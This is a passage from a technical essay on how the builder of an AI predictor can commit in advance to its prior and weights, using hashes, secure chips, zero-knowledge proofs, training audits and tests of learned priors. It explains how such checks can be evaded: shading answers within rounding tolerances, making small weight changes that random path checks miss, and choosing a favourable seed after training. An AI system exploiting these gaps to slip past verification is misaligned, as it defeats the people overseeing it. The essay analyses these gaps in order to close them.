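where $\ell$ is the log-odds of the answer. This weakens the guarantee. A successful check now shows only that the reported answer is within $\varepsilon$ of what the committed predictor gives, and a builder can shade every answer by that much without failing. With a tolerance of 0.05, it could move an even chance to 0.512. That is much less than the late chooser's 0.71, but it can matter close to a threshold. If the committed predictor gives a 0.51 probability of liver damage, the builder could report 0.498, and a regulator who blocks drugs above 50% would approve this one.

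This kind of shading is easy to detect over many answers, because ordinary rounding errors should fall on both sides of zero. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, their average over 25 checked answers has a standard deviation of 0.004, and a consistent bias of 0.05 would be more than 12 times that. A checker should therefore record the size and direction of the errors as well as how many answers fell within the tolerance.

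Rounding causes more trouble when the predictor writes text before its answer. A language model produces one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one it produces, and the rest of the text may then differ too. Suppose the hypothesis generator is a language model, and it proposes contamination in the original run but not in the rerun. In the liver example, the answer would jump from 0.43 to 0.75, although nobody cheated. That is a difference of 1.39 in log-odds, about twice the late chooser's gain. A tolerance wide enough to allow it would also allow the late chooser's gain, which would make the check nearly worthless.

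A better approach is to include the generator's proposals in the receipt. The checker can then test separately whether the committed generator could have produced those proposals and whether the predictor assigns the right probability given them. The builder could still decide some near-ties in its own favour, but it would have much less freedom than a tolerance of 1.39 would give it.

The builder can also prevent the rounding differences by forcing the chip to add numbers in a fixed order, or by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same total in any order as long as no number exceeds what the chip can store. Either step can reduce speed or precision, and the manifest would have to specify which one was used.

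### Keeping the weights private

A builder that doesn't want to publish its weights can show them to an auditor in confidence. The auditor hashes them, compares the result with the log and reruns the predictor to check a sample of its answers. Earthquake testing centres already do something close to this with forecasting code. This again takes one run per checked answer, but everyone else now has to trust the auditor's honesty and competence.

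Using two auditors with opposing interests might require less trust. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol in which two servers run the model and at least one is honest, but nobody knows which. If their answers differ, a referee searches for the point where they first diverged. In the basic version of this search, the referee compares the two records halfway through the computation, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For a computation of a billion steps, about 30 rounds isolate a single disputed step, which is the only one the referee has to redo. For the liver predictor, the servers could belong to the drug company and to its critics. Honest runs on the two servers would have to match to the last digit, though, or the search might end at a harmless rounding difference.

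A secure chip can do the job of the auditor. Some processors have an isolated area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes whatever code and weights the owner loads into that area. It then signs a statement that software with this hash gave this answer, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A user can compare the hash with the log without seeing the weights. The slowdown is usually small, perhaps a few percent for a large model, because the chip calculates in the ordinary way and only has to encrypt data that enters or leaves the protected area.

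The weakness of this method is physical access. Researchers have repeatedly extracted keys from secure processors that they could open or attach equipment to. The builder of a predictor may well own the chips and also have a reason to cheat, so it would be safer to run the predictor in a data centre that belongs to someone else.

### Proving the calculation

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a reader verify that a statement is true without learning the secret behind it, which here is the model's weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to apply such proofs to many kinds of models.

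The builder first translates the model into a *circuit*, a long list of elementary operations. This yields a proving key, which the builder uses, and a much smaller verification key for everyone else. For an input $x$ and an answer $y$, the builder then computes

$$\text{Prove}(pk, W, x, y) \rightarrow \pi$$

where $pk$ is the proving key, $W$ the weights and $\pi$ the proof. The proof comes with a hash of the weights, $H(W)$. A user who checks it learns that somebody holds weights with this hash, and that those weights turn $x$ into $y$. If $H(W)$ matches the hash in the manifest, the answer came from the committed model. The weights stay secret, although South and colleagues note that the proof gives away the model's general architecture.

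Anchuri and colleagues estimate that generating such a proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much computation as the original task, because the prover has to do computationally heavy cryptography for every elementary step. They cite a proof time of about 15 minutes for zkLLM, a proof system for language models, on a model with up to 13 billion parameters. That figure dates from 2024, so current systems may well be faster. But a predictor that weighs several hypotheses may run its network many times for one answer. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 20 runs would take five hours on one machine.

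South and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with this. With "predict, then prove", the user gets the answer at once and the proof later, which is fine when a regulator will take weeks to decide. Alternatively, the builder proves only the answers that somebody challenges. Each proof covers a single answer, so challengers should pick some answers at random as well as suspicious ones. Random challenges deter cheating as an auditor's random checks do, and the builder can respond to them without revealing its weights.

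These proofs don't entirely avoid the rounding problem. The circuit uses a rounded version of the model, so South and colleagues expect a later proof to match the original answer only within certain accuracy bounds, and someone still has to choose a tolerance.

### Recording the work and auditing the record

In schemes that need less computation, the builder commits to a record of each computation as it answers, before it knows which parts a checker will want to see. CommitLLM, by Carrone, Kingston and colleagues, does this for *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. It is meant to reveal whether a provider ran the weights it named, changed how the model picks words, or edited the response afterwards. The provider keeps its normal software and doesn't produce a proof for each response, but recording the computation adds 12 to 14% to its work. For a Llama model with 70 billion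 parameters, a routine check takes 1.3 milliseconds per token on an ordinary processor, so a user could check a 1,000-token answer in about 1.3 seconds.

Users could then check every answer instead of one in ten, and a builder who swapped priors could no longer expect to go undetected most of the time. But if the builder keeps its weights secret, an auditor with access to them would presumably have to do the checking.

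Anchuri and colleagues go further and check only a few random parts of the computation. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron's value, $a_j$, depends on the values $a_i$ of the neurons that feed into it:

$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i\Big)$$

The $w_{ij}$ are the weights, and $\phi$ is a fixed function. The server commits to the values of all the neurons in a Merkle tree. The checker picks a random neuron in the last layer and asks the server to reveal its value and those of the neurons feeding into it. Suppose two neurons with values 2 and 1 feed into it, the committed weights are 0.5 and −0.3, and $\phi$ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The neuron's value should be 0.7, so the checker catches a server that recorded 0.9. If the value is right, the checker picks one of those two neurons, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the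 input.

Following a path works better than checking neurons at random. In Anchuri and colleagues' experiments, two different models tended to show discrepancies only in the later layers, so a random check in an early layer would usually miss them. A path always passes through the late layers and ends at the input, which the server can't change.

The server needs only milliseconds to produce the evidence. Tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model, supported the method, and several natural attempts to forge a record failed. But Anchuri and colleagues only conjecture that forgery is hard in general. In its basic form, their method also reveals some of the model's internal values, so it isn't zero-knowledge.

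The main drawback for a committed prior is that the formal guarantee covers only models that behave substantially differently from the right one. A builder who wants lenient answers about drugs might change very little. Suppose it alters the weights into 1% of the neurons in one layer. If each path is equally likely to pass through any neuron in that layer, it has a 1% chance of hitting an altered one, and $k$ paths detect the change with probability

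$$1 - 0.99^k$$

This probability is 63% for 100 paths and 95% for 300. Checking random paths therefore defends well against a provider who runs a smaller model to save money, but less well against someone who has slightly biased the right model. Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method for settings where users make many queries or where providers face penalties if caught.

### A faithful answer from a bad prior

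Suppose the drug company had guessed the blood test result, committed to the prior of 0.036 in January as its only entry, and in June supplied a valid proof that its predictor puts the probability of liver damage at 0.10. Every check would pass, but the proof would show only that the arithmetic is correct. It wouldn't show that 0.036 was a reasonable prior or that about one in ten such drugs damages the liver. Proofs of inference also don't show how the builder trained the predictor, because they take the finished weights as given.

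South and colleagues developed their method mainly so that a company could prove its model's score on a test without revealing the weights. A predictor's builder could also use it to prove how accurately its committed model answers a public panel of reference queries.

Such a score depends heavily on which queries are in the panel, and an average can hide a bias that affects only some of them. South and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition system with good overall accuracy that works much better on white and male faces. Suppose ten queries in a panel of 100 are about drugs, and the predictor lowers the log-odds of harm by 0.5 on each of those and is unbiased on the rest. The average bias over the panel would be only 0.05. The builder could prove that figure is correct, but the answers the regulator gets about drugs would still be ten times as biased.

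## What can be fixed in advance when the prior is learned from data?

A hash fixes a file whether or not anyone can understand it. If somebody has written the prior down, critics can read the published file, find that it gives liver damage a prior of 0.2, for example, and argue that it should be 0.5. A trained network's file has no line that states this probability. The network's prior, before it receives the evidence in a query, is encoded in its *weights*, which are millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose one by one.

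The builder of a predictor that learns its prior from data can still commit to the finished weights, the procedure that produced them, or the program that generated the training data.

### Where a learned prior comes from

Even a network with a single weight $w$ has a prior of sorts. Suppose the weight starts at $w_0$, the training data fit best at $\hat w$, and each training step closes a tenth of the remaining distance. After $t$ steps the weight is

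$$w_t = 0.9^t\, w_0 + (1 - 0.9^t)\,\hat w$$

This is a weighted average of the starting value and the value that best fits the data. A Bayesian often does the same arithmetic to combine a prior guess with data. Here the starting value serves as the guess, and the number of steps determines its weight, which is 35% after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty. Large networks don't follow such a simple formula, but in them too, choices that look like engineering affect the answers in the way a prior does.

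| Part | What it contributes | Can an outsider read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Which patterns the network can represent, and which it learns easily | Yes, if the builder publishes it |
| Starting weights | The answers before training, which survive wherever training changes little | Only as numbers or a random seed |
| Training data and their order | Most of what the network expects about the world | In principle, but nobody can read it all |
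| Objective | What counts as a good answer, such as accuracy or the approval of human raters | Yes |
| Stopping rule | How far the data pull the network away from its start | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Later changes, which can move probabilities as well as tone | Partly |
| Trained hypothesis generator | Which explanations the system considers for a query | No, but anyone with a copy can run it |

Bengio and colleagues distinguish two starting assumptions in the Scientist AI, the prior $P_0$ over causal models and a distribution $\mu$ over what the Predictor might answer at initialisation. If training reached the posterior exactly, $\mu$ would have no effect. Real training runs stop short of that, and where an error remains, the answer depends partly on $\mu$, the architecture and the stopping rule. A builder could therefore publish a short, fair $P_0$ and still release a predictor whose answers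 about rare side effects depend more on the choices in the other rows of the table.

The design also avoids starting from a pre-trained language model, which would bring in expectations learned from unsorted text. But Bengio and colleagues suggest trying a pre-trained model as an experiment, and a builder with a small budget might well prefer it. The predictor's initial weights would then encode a different prior from the one the builder had written down.

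### Three things a builder could commit to

| Committed object | What it pins down | How much a reader can learn from it | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Every answer, to within rounding | Almost nothing without running them | One run per answer |
| Training code, data and seed | The weights, if training is exactly repeatable | What went in and what the builder left out | A full training run, or a proof |
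| Generator of synthetic training tasks | The answers that the network should approximate | The whole prior, as a program | Small tests on freshly generated tasks |

Committing to the weights is easy and exact, and it prevents anyone from choosing the prior after the fact, but it does not reveal a bias the prior already has. If the training data are on record, a critic could notice that the critical trial reports are missing, but would have to repeat the training to confirm that these data produced these weights. A generator is the easiest of the three to inspect, but it specifies only what the network was supposed to learn.

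A builder can put all three in its manifest. The weights identify the predictor, and the other two help outsiders decide whether to trust it.

### When the prior is a program

Some networks learn their prior entirely from a program that somebody wrote. A *prior-fitted network* trains on invented datasets. For each one, the program picks a process that could have produced the data, generates a table from it, and hides some of the answers. The network sees the rest of the table and predicts what is missing. The Neuralk-AI Research Team (2026), in *Seldon TFM family*, writes the training loss as

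$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_\theta(y^\star \mid x^\star, D)\right]$$

where $D$ is the visible part of the table, $x^\star$ a new row, $y^\star$ its hidden answer, and $q_\theta$ the network's probability for that answer. The average runs over everything the program might generate. On this score a forecaster does best by reporting the true frequency of each answer among cases that look the same, and that frequency is the Bayesian posterior under the program's prior.

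In the liver example, suppose the program invents 1,000 drugs, of which 200 damage the liver, and gives a high blood test reading to 60% of the damaging drugs and 20% of the harmless ones. That makes 120 damaging drugs with a high reading and 160 harmless ones. A network trained on many such batches learns that a drug with a high reading has a 120/280, or 0.43, probability of damaging the liver. This matches what Bayes' rule gave for a prior of 0.2, though nobody programmed the rule into the network. The prior is one number in the program, where a critic can find it. If that number is changed so that 800 of the 1,000 drugs are damaging, the network learns to answer 0.92 instead.

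TabPFN, the best-known network of this kind, predicts missing entries in data tables. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), which extends the method, TabPFN was trained on about 130 million synthetic datasets. The program that generates these datasets draws random structural causal models, which are networks of variables where each variable is a noisy function of others. Once trained, TabPFN can make predictions for a user's real table without further training.

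Small details of a program that generates synthetic training tables can matter. The Neuralk-AI team discards every synthetic table in which the features can't predict the target. This sensibly avoids wasting computation, but it also teaches the network to expect that features nearly always predict the target. A drug predictor built this way might find a signal in a blood test that has none. An outsider who reads the rule can object to it, which would be much harder if the network had learned the same expectation from web text.

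There is good evidence that the program matters. In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) changed only the synthetic tasks and kept the architecture, optimiser and amount of computation the same. Their generator adds the flaws of real data, such as missing values and columns whose relationship to the target is strong in the visible rows but weakens or reverses in the rows to be predicted. Networks trained on these tasks were more accurate and more robust on real tables.

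Few builders publish the program. In *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that most of the table-predicting models on a popular leaderboard come with weights and code for running them, but not enough to reproduce their training. TabPFN is among those whose training code is not public. Zhao and colleagues could reproduce two generators exactly and approximated two more from the descriptions in papers. One of the two they reproduced exactly was the generator for TabICLv2. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026, *TabICLv2*) released that generator and the model's training code, so TabICLv2 comes closer than TabPFN to showing what a published prior would look like.

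Zhao and colleagues also summarised each generator by describing every table with 21 numbers, such as the share of missing cells and the imbalance between classes, and counting how many real datasets lay close to at least one of 1,024 synthetic ones. For TabICLv2's generator, 58% of the classification datasets in one benchmark did, and for the reconstruction of another model's generator, none did. A drug regulator could use the same method to check whether its own trials resemble any data the prior was designed for. Models whose generators covered more of the real datasets also tended to predict better, but mostly because one model led on both.

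Publishing a generator doesn't guarantee that the network follows it. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Klötergens and colleagues, who found that the table-predicting networks they tested give probabilities that are inconsistent with any single distribution. Such a network has no exact prior, whatever generator it was trained on. Outsiders can measure how far a network departs from its generator by testing it on newly generated tasks whose correct answers are known. The Neuralk-AI team built ten families of such tests, including one in which the answer depends on whether eight binary digits contain an odd number of ones. Only three of the models they tested solved that one.

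The larger limitation is that the Scientist AI is supposed to answer questions in ordinary language about drugs, elections and the weather, while these programs generate plausible tables of numbers. A program that generated data for such questions would have to simulate much of the world, and its author's views about the world would go into the simulation. Some builders of table models already supplement the synthetic data with real tables, so their programs no longer contain the whole prior.

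### Asking a language model for its prior

A language model's prior comes from text, so an outsider has to infer it from the model's answers, most directly by asking for it. Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude how strongly age, sex, cholesterol and other factors affect the risk of heart disease. All three got the direction of every effect right but differed on size and certainty. Each model gave a confident set of priors and a cautious one, and rated the confident set as more trustworthy. For Claude and Gemini, the confident set agreed less well with real patient data than the cautious set did.

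Overconfidence of this sort is common. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for population statistics with 95% intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time. The models' intervals contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, but longer reasoning gave no consistent improvement. On questions from a US health survey, the estimates tended to be too low, with a median of 18% against a true median of 40%. A regulator who relied on such a predictor would tend to underestimate common health problems because of a persistent bias that nobody had chosen.

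Answers also depend on how somebody asks:

- In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a change to the prompt, telling the model that squared error would determine its score, moved the stated probabilities by a typical 0.12. Answers to the original prompt already had a spread of about 0.10. For a Llama model the change was 0.22.
- Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, introduced the same new information either as something "you learned" or as something "someone said". In 13 of 15 model configurations, the hearsay version moved the probability measurably less, by 2 to 9 percentage points.
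- Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates instead of one. This cut the share of answers at the extremes of the scale in all 15 configurations, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points.

The hearsay effect is not necessarily a fault, since hearsay is weaker evidence. It resembles the Scientist AI's distinction between facts and communication acts. The effect of the answer format is harder to defend, because asking for five estimates adds no evidence about the world. A change of 0.12 moves an even chance to 0.62, as much as a one-standard-deviation shift among the eight priors in the earlier illustration. A builder that commits to the weights but keeps control of the prompt and answer format can still adjust the prior, so the manifest should specify both exactly.

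*Had enough of experts?* (2024), an early comparison, found that priors elicited from language models varied more between models than between tasks. A commitment to use "a leading language model" would therefore leave the prior largely undetermined.

### Inferring a prior from behaviour

The priors a model states may also differ from those it uses. *AutoElicit* (2024) compared the priors that GPT-3.5 stated with those that seemed to explain its predictions when it was given data, and the two didn't match. Publishing a model's stated priors could therefore mislead users about its actual answers.

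In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) took a method psychologists use to infer people's priors from behaviour and applied it to GPT-4. They told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If it said 78, they drew a new age at random between 1 and 78 and asked again. They ran 100 chains of these questions, each 12 rounds long.

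The method works if each answer is a random draw from the model's posterior. The chain then alternates between drawing a hypothesis given the data and drawing data given the hypothesis. After enough rounds, the first age no longer affects the answers, and they follow the prior. The distributions from GPT-4 looked much like those from people. Zhu and Griffiths also used the method on questions that are hard to check, such as when superhuman AI will arrive.

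*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed how this can go wrong. In one task, the model sees ten coin flips and predicts how many of the next hundred will be heads, and its prediction sets the odds for the next ten flips. When this was repeated, GPT-4's predictions ended near all heads or all tails, which suggests a prior that coins are extremely biased. But a model with no prior could produce the same result by repeating the proportion it sees. If it sees seven heads and predicts 70, the following sets of ten might contain eight, then nine, then ten heads, after which it would predict 100 every time.

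Varying the starting flips can distinguish the two explanations. A true prior should appear wherever the chain starts, but if a model copies the observed frequency, the share of its chains ending in all heads depends on the starting flips. GPT-4o mini's results fit copying, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled around one half from every start. All the models passed the test on life expectancy. An auditor who uses this method on a committed predictor should therefore vary the starting values and discard any "prior" that changes with them.

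### Evidence that is already in the prior

"Before the evidence" has no clear meaning for a model trained on much of the world's text, because that text already contains much of the evidence that users will later supply.

Suppose the high blood test in the liver example appeared in a published report that was in the training data. If the model learned from it correctly, training raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.75. A user then pastes the report into the query. A predictor that treats it as new evidence multiplies the odds by three again and answers 9 to 1, or 0.90. It has counted the same blood test twice, and the extra shift in log-odds is 1.10, larger than the 0.71 that the late chooser gained in the earlier illustration.

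An ideal Bayesian predictor avoids this because it assigns probability one to a report already in its dataset, so hearing about the report again changes nothing. The Scientist AI's records include the source, venue and date of each communication act, which should make duplicates easier to recognise. A summary with the names removed would be harder to match to the original.

A builder can also overcount evidence by pooling many answers. If $K$ estimates have independent errors, each with variance $S$, the variance of their average is $S/K$. If they all share a bias $b$, the average is still off by $b$ however large $K$ is, but the stated uncertainty keeps shrinking. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, found that language models come close to this second case. The errors in their elicited priors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated draws and reworded prompts, and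 nearly as strongly between two companies' models. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. Treating them as 20 independent experts would make the stated uncertainty about 4.5 times too small.

Synthetic training data avoid the first kind of double counting because the invented tables contain no real blood tests. Some information about real data still gets in, because the designers compare generators by how well the resulting networks perform on real benchmarks.

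For language models, a training cut-off date is a partial substitute. Zou and Liu collected 1,434 New York home sales recorded between 20 May and 30 June 2026, after the cut-off of the model they tested. They used the model to generate a prior for how size, age and other features affect the price. When there were 20 sales to learn from, predictions using this prior had errors 5.8% smaller than those using the best standard prior, but the advantage disappeared by 100 sales. The model can't have memorised those sales, but Zou and Liu note that it could have recalled stable relationships from older ones.

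A prior is meant to provide that kind of recall. But nobody can say exactly which older evidence the model has used, so a user who supplies that evidence again can't correct for counting it twice. Outsiders also usually have to trust the builder's statement of the cut-off.

A cryptographic commitment helps with the second problem. If the builder posts a hash of the weights in January, those weights can't have been trained on the result of a blood test taken in June. The date in the log proves the latest possible training cut-off, even if the builder discloses nothing about its training data. The commitment can't rule out training on evidence from before January, and a predictor that searches the web has no effective cut-off unless each receipt stores what the search returned.

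### Committing to a way of learning

If the hypotheses have to come from data, a builder can commit to the method that will find them. *Augmenting Pre-Analysis Plans with Machine Learning* (Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Jann Spiess, 2019) proposes a similar approach for experiments. Researchers often expect a programme to help people without knowing which outcomes will change, and with a conventional pre-analysis plan they have to guess. The paper proposes that they instead specify what they can and name a machine-learning procedure to handle the rest. It shows that adding the procedure reduces statistical power by a limited amount in the worst case and can increase it a lot.

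For example, the plan for a job-training experiment could name an algorithm that predicts who received the training from what happened to people afterward. If its predictions beat chance for people whose data it wasn't fitted to, the training changed something. The algorithm may search through thousands of patterns, but the search is part of the declared test, so the researchers can calculate how often the whole procedure would find an effect when there is none.

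A predictor's builder could commit in the same way to the training code, the stopping rule and a rule for collecting data, such as "every trial in a named public registry, whatever its result". The data would arrive later and determine the weights. This would give "before the data" a meaning again, at least for data that arrive after the commitment, and would prevent the builder from dropping a trial whose result it dislikes. Extending the proposal to predictors combines separate ideas, and no detailed version appears to exist.

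The same commitment could cover corrections to the output. Hobor and colleagues corrected the overconfident intervals with *conformal prediction*. They measured the models' errors on 30% of the questions, widened the intervals accordingly, and tested them on the rest. Coverage came close to 95% in most cases. A builder could register the widening rule in advance and apply it as answers become known, but this would require enough similar queries whose answers do become known.

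Declaring a procedure does little good if the builder can secretly use another one, so somebody has to check that the released weights came from the declared procedure.

### Proving where the weights came from

The obvious check is to repeat the training. That may be affordable for a small network such as the smallest Seldon model, which has 27 million parameters, but for a leading language model it could cost as much as the original run, perhaps \$100 million. The second run must also avoid the rounding differences that affect reruns of single answers, because they accumulate over a long training run.

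In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a cheaper way. Before training, the builder publishes

$$h = H\big(H(\text{specification}) \,\|\, \text{root}(\text{dataset}) \,\|\, \text{root}(w_0)\big)$$

where the roots come from Merkle trees and $w_0$ are the starting weights. The specification describes one complete training step, including the architecture, the batch size and the seed that shuffles the data, so the commitment also covers the order of the examples. The builder can keep the specification secret.

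During training, the builder records hashes of the intermediate results at every step. An auditor later picks a step and some random entries from its results. The builder reruns that step and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the entries match both the recorded hashes and the declared procedure. A device under the auditor's control watches the traffic between the machines, which makes it hard to fake the records of a run. An auditor who checks 4,605 random entries from a step would almost certainly notice a deviation that affects 1% of that step's entries.

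Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or \$2 million to \$10 million on a \$100 million run. Most of that would pay for making the arithmetic exactly repeatable. They cite an earlier estimate that existing techniques would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Their own figure is a projection, because nobody has built the system. They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of training that adjusts the weights, at a useful scale.

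The plan covers only the main training stage of *dense* models, which use all their weights for every word. It doesn't yet cover models that activate only a few parts at a time, or later reinforcement learning. The omission of reinforcement learning matters less for the Scientist AI, whose design rules out rewards that depend on what happens after an answer. But for a predictor adapted from an ordinary chatbot, it would leave an important part of the prior unproven.

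Sampling has limits too. If the builder alters one step in a run of a million and the auditor checks a thousand at random, the chance of picking the altered step is 0.1%. Further training might undo the effect of a single early change, but a change near the end leaves less training to undo it, so auditors should probably always check the last steps.

They mainly aim to enforce limits on computing power, but the builder could also make binding claims about its data. For example, it could promise that a public classifier will flag at most a certain share of the dataset. The builder's zero-knowledge proof would then include running the classifier on a sample of the committed entries, so the auditor could check the promise without seeing the data. A drug regulator might want such a promise about the balance between company-funded and independent trials. Even a perfect proof would show only that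 the weights came from the declared data and code, so the builder could still have tried several seeds or datasets before declaring one.

### Describing a prior that nobody can read

Outsiders can learn a good deal about committed weights by testing them, without inspecting them directly. The simplest step is to publish the predictor's answers to a fixed set of queries, with the exact prompts. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) does this with priors from language models. It archives the 50 sampled priors behind each combination of dataset and model variant, and treats these samples, rather than the model names, as the reproducible record. Readers can still examine the samples if a company withdraws its model.

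For the liver predictor, several kinds of query would be informative:

- **No evidence.** The answer about a new drug with an empty context shows the prior for that query. An answer of 0.2 where most experts would say 0.5 is a reason to ask questions.
- **One piece of evidence.** If a test result is three times likelier under liver damage, the odds should triple. A much smaller change may mean that the predictor distrusts the test or has already counted it.
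- **Changed names.** When Zou and Liu removed the names of the variables, Claude Opus 4.7 fell back on the same uninformative prior every time. An auditor could replace a drug's name with a code in the same way. If the predicted risk jumps, the name was carrying information, which might be real knowledge about the drug or a lean towards its maker.
- **Both sides of a question.** The probabilities of damage and no damage should add up to one, and a change of wording shouldn't move them much.

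The hypothesis generator needs a separate test, because a single answer doesn't show which explanations the generator failed to propose. An auditor can run the generator many times on the same query and count how often it proposes each explanation. If contamination never comes up in 300 independent runs, the generator probably proposes it less than 1% of the time, and most answers will be nearer to 0.75 than to 0.43.

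Zou and Liu's correlations suggest that comparing the predictor with others could fail to reveal a bias. If different companies' models share most of their errors, agreement between them is weak evidence that any of them is right. The problem may be smaller than the correlations suggest, because much of the shared error arose when the models described each variable's effect on its own, although the task called for its effect with the others held constant. Once Zou and Liu removed that part, the correlations between models fell to between 0.09 and 0.78 in most of the benchmarks.

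A panel of queries can cover only a tiny fraction of what users might ask, and a builder that knows the panel in advance can train its predictor to look good on those queries. An outsider should therefore choose the queries after the hash of the weights is in the log, and the builder should publish all the answers before the predictor goes into use.

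## Can a biased prior be chosen before it is committed?

A commitment proves that a file hasn't changed since a certain date, but not how the builder chose it. Suppose the builder of the liver predictor trains 50 versions with the same code and data, changing only the random seed. All 50 are equally accurate on past drugs but give somewhat different predictions for new ones. The builder tries each version on drugs like its client's, keeps the one that predicts the lowest risks, posts its hash and deletes the other 49. The chosen version would pass every check described so far, even a full repeat of the training with the declared seed.

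Bengio and colleagues forbid this in principle for the Scientist AI, because consequence invariance keeps the effects of answers out of training. Even if each of the 50 runs met that requirement, the builder would violate it by choosing among them afterwards. The choice also weakens the guarantee from their safety theorem, which covers only a single training process. If one run has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous predictor, 100 independent runs have about a one-in-10,000 chance of producing at least one, which someone looking for it could then pick.

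### How much do equally accurate models disagree?

The builder gains from this only if equally accurate models give different answers, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) measured how far someone could exploit it on four public datasets. For each dataset, they chose the most accurate of several hundred candidates as a reference model, as an analyst with no stake in the result might. They then trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models with different methods, settings, data cleaning and seeds, and kept those whose error was within 1% of the reference model's. They counted the people for whom at least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision.

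| What the models predict | People tested | Near-equal models | Decisions that at least one reverses | With extra accuracy and fairness checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of home-equity credit | 1,899 | 56 | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Rearrest within two years | 563 | 275 | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Income above \$50,000 | 9,761 | 90 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Good or bad credit (Germany) | 200 | 26 | 48.5% | 35.0% |

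A builder who has to commit to one model can't reverse all these decisions at once, so the table is most relevant to a builder who cares about only one case.

Chou and colleagues also examined a bias that affects many answers together. They trained models on 17,910 days of Californian wildfires to predict extreme growth, then used them to estimate how often it would have occurred in a pre-industrial climate. The reference model attributed 32% of the risk to climate change. Estimates from models with nearly equal performance ranged from −11%, meaning that climate change made extreme growth rarer, to 48%. The extra checks narrowed the range to between 1% and 32%. Nobody can observe those fires in a pre-industrial climate, so a model's accuracy on real days does little to narrow the estimate. A predictor's builder would have similar freedom to influence its answers to queries that nobody can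 score.

Changing the random seed alone can produce enough variation for someone to choose a biased prior. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. On a standard set of small photographs, networks that performed almost equally well disagreed about up to half of the test images. On pictures of clothing, the figure was typically below 20%. These figures include every image on which even one network disagreed, so they show what a determined chooser could find. Two networks picked at random would disagree much less often. Seeds also affect language models. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same fine-tuning gave a small Llama model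 a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

Disagreement isn't always this common. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 models that performed about equally well at predicting which of 1,881 people released from Catalan prisons in 2019 would return. Two models drawn at random gave the same prediction about 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people, even though the models weighted the facts about each person quite differently. The disputed cases were mostly close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have increased agreement. Every model had to have similar error rates across groups, and a prisoner's progress could never raise the risk score. Requirements like these might also make it harder for a predictor's builder to choose a model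 for the answers it gives, though a builder who cares about one of the disputed 30% or so of cases could still do so.

A large test set stops a builder from passing off luck as accuracy, but the builder can still choose among models, some of which are equally accurate yet lean in different directions. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that reporting the best of ten seeds inflates AUC, a common accuracy score, by 0.016 on average, and by 0.026 with the best of 100. That gain is pure luck, and it practically disappears once a dataset has 5,000 cases.

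### Constants with nothing up the sleeve

Cryptographers have faced a similar problem for decades. Many encryption standards contain constants, which are numbers that every user shares. A designer could propose a constant that they secretly know makes the system breakable. Publishing the constant holds everyone to the same value, as a commitment would, but doesn't reveal why the designer chose it.

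The best-known case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards institute NIST adopted in 2006. The standard didn't adequately explain where the generator's two constants came from. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever generated the constants could know a secret number linking them and use it to predict the generator's output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had arranged this, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. *Standardization for the black hat* (Bernstein, 2016), a set of lecture slides, lists work on the generator under the title "Dual EC: a standardized back door".

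To avoid such suspicion, designers use *nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers*, constants from a source they seemingly couldn't control, such as the digits of π. The SHA-2 family of hash functions uses the cube roots of small primes. In *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015), a satire known as BADA55, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues asked how much freedom this leaves designers. They wrote from the viewpoint of a saboteur who wants a standards body to adopt a weak elliptic curve. Many encryption systems use elliptic curves, and the saboteur knows a secret weakness in a small share of them. As a harmless stand-in for the weakness, they used the string BADA55 in one of the numbers that define the curve.

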